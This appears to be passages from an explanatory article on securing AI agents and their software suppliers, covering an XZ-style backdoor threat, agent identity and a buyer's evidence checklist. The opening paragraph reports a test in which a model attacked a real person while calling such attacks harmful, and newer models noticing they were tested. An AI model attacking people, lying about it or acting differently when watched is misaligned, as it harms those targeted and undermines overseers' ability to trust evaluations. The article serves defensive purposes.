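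When the institute later replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left it connected to the internet, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary user's agent would behave this way.

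The method closely resembles the XZ attack, which took more than two years of work. One person with capable AI agents might try something similar on hundreds of projects at once, so maintainers can no longer assume that several friendly accounts making the same request belong to different people.

Maintainers also have less time to be careful. In an October 2026 Linux Foundation survey, respondents considered 25% of incoming code contributions to be "AI slop".

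Verifying identities helps only a little. In November, the foundation took on the Agent Name Service, a project to give AI agents identities that others can check. This could show a maintainer which agent sent a change, but Jia Tan's changes came from Jia Tan's own account, so checking the sender's identity would not have exposed them as malicious.

The refund agent's supplier can accept contributions from strangers, because it can judge a small code change on its merits. It should be much slower to let anyone approve changes or publish releases. It could require two employees to approve each release and have an automated service build the release directly from the public code. It could also refuse any file that reviewers can't read, including test data, unless the project contains readable code that generates it. This rule would have made the XZ backdoor much harder to hide.

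### What a buyer can ask for

A supplier with open code may have none of the following evidence, and one with closed code can provide most of it by letting in an outside auditor. The shop's owner can ask for all of it without being able to program:

- *An independent rebuild.* Someone outside the company has built the program from its source code and got the same hash as the file the shop installs.
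- *Proof of what is running.* If the supplier hosts the agent, it provides a signed hardware report that covers the settings as well as the program.
- *Review records.* The shop picks ten recent changes, and the supplier shows who approved each one. The approver should never be the author.
- *Release rights.* The supplier names everyone who can publish a new version and says how many of them have to agree.
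- *Repair times.* For the last five serious flaws, the supplier gives the dates when it received the report and released the fix.
- *Attack tests on the exact model version.* The supplier answers the four questions about attack tests that the shop asked before release.
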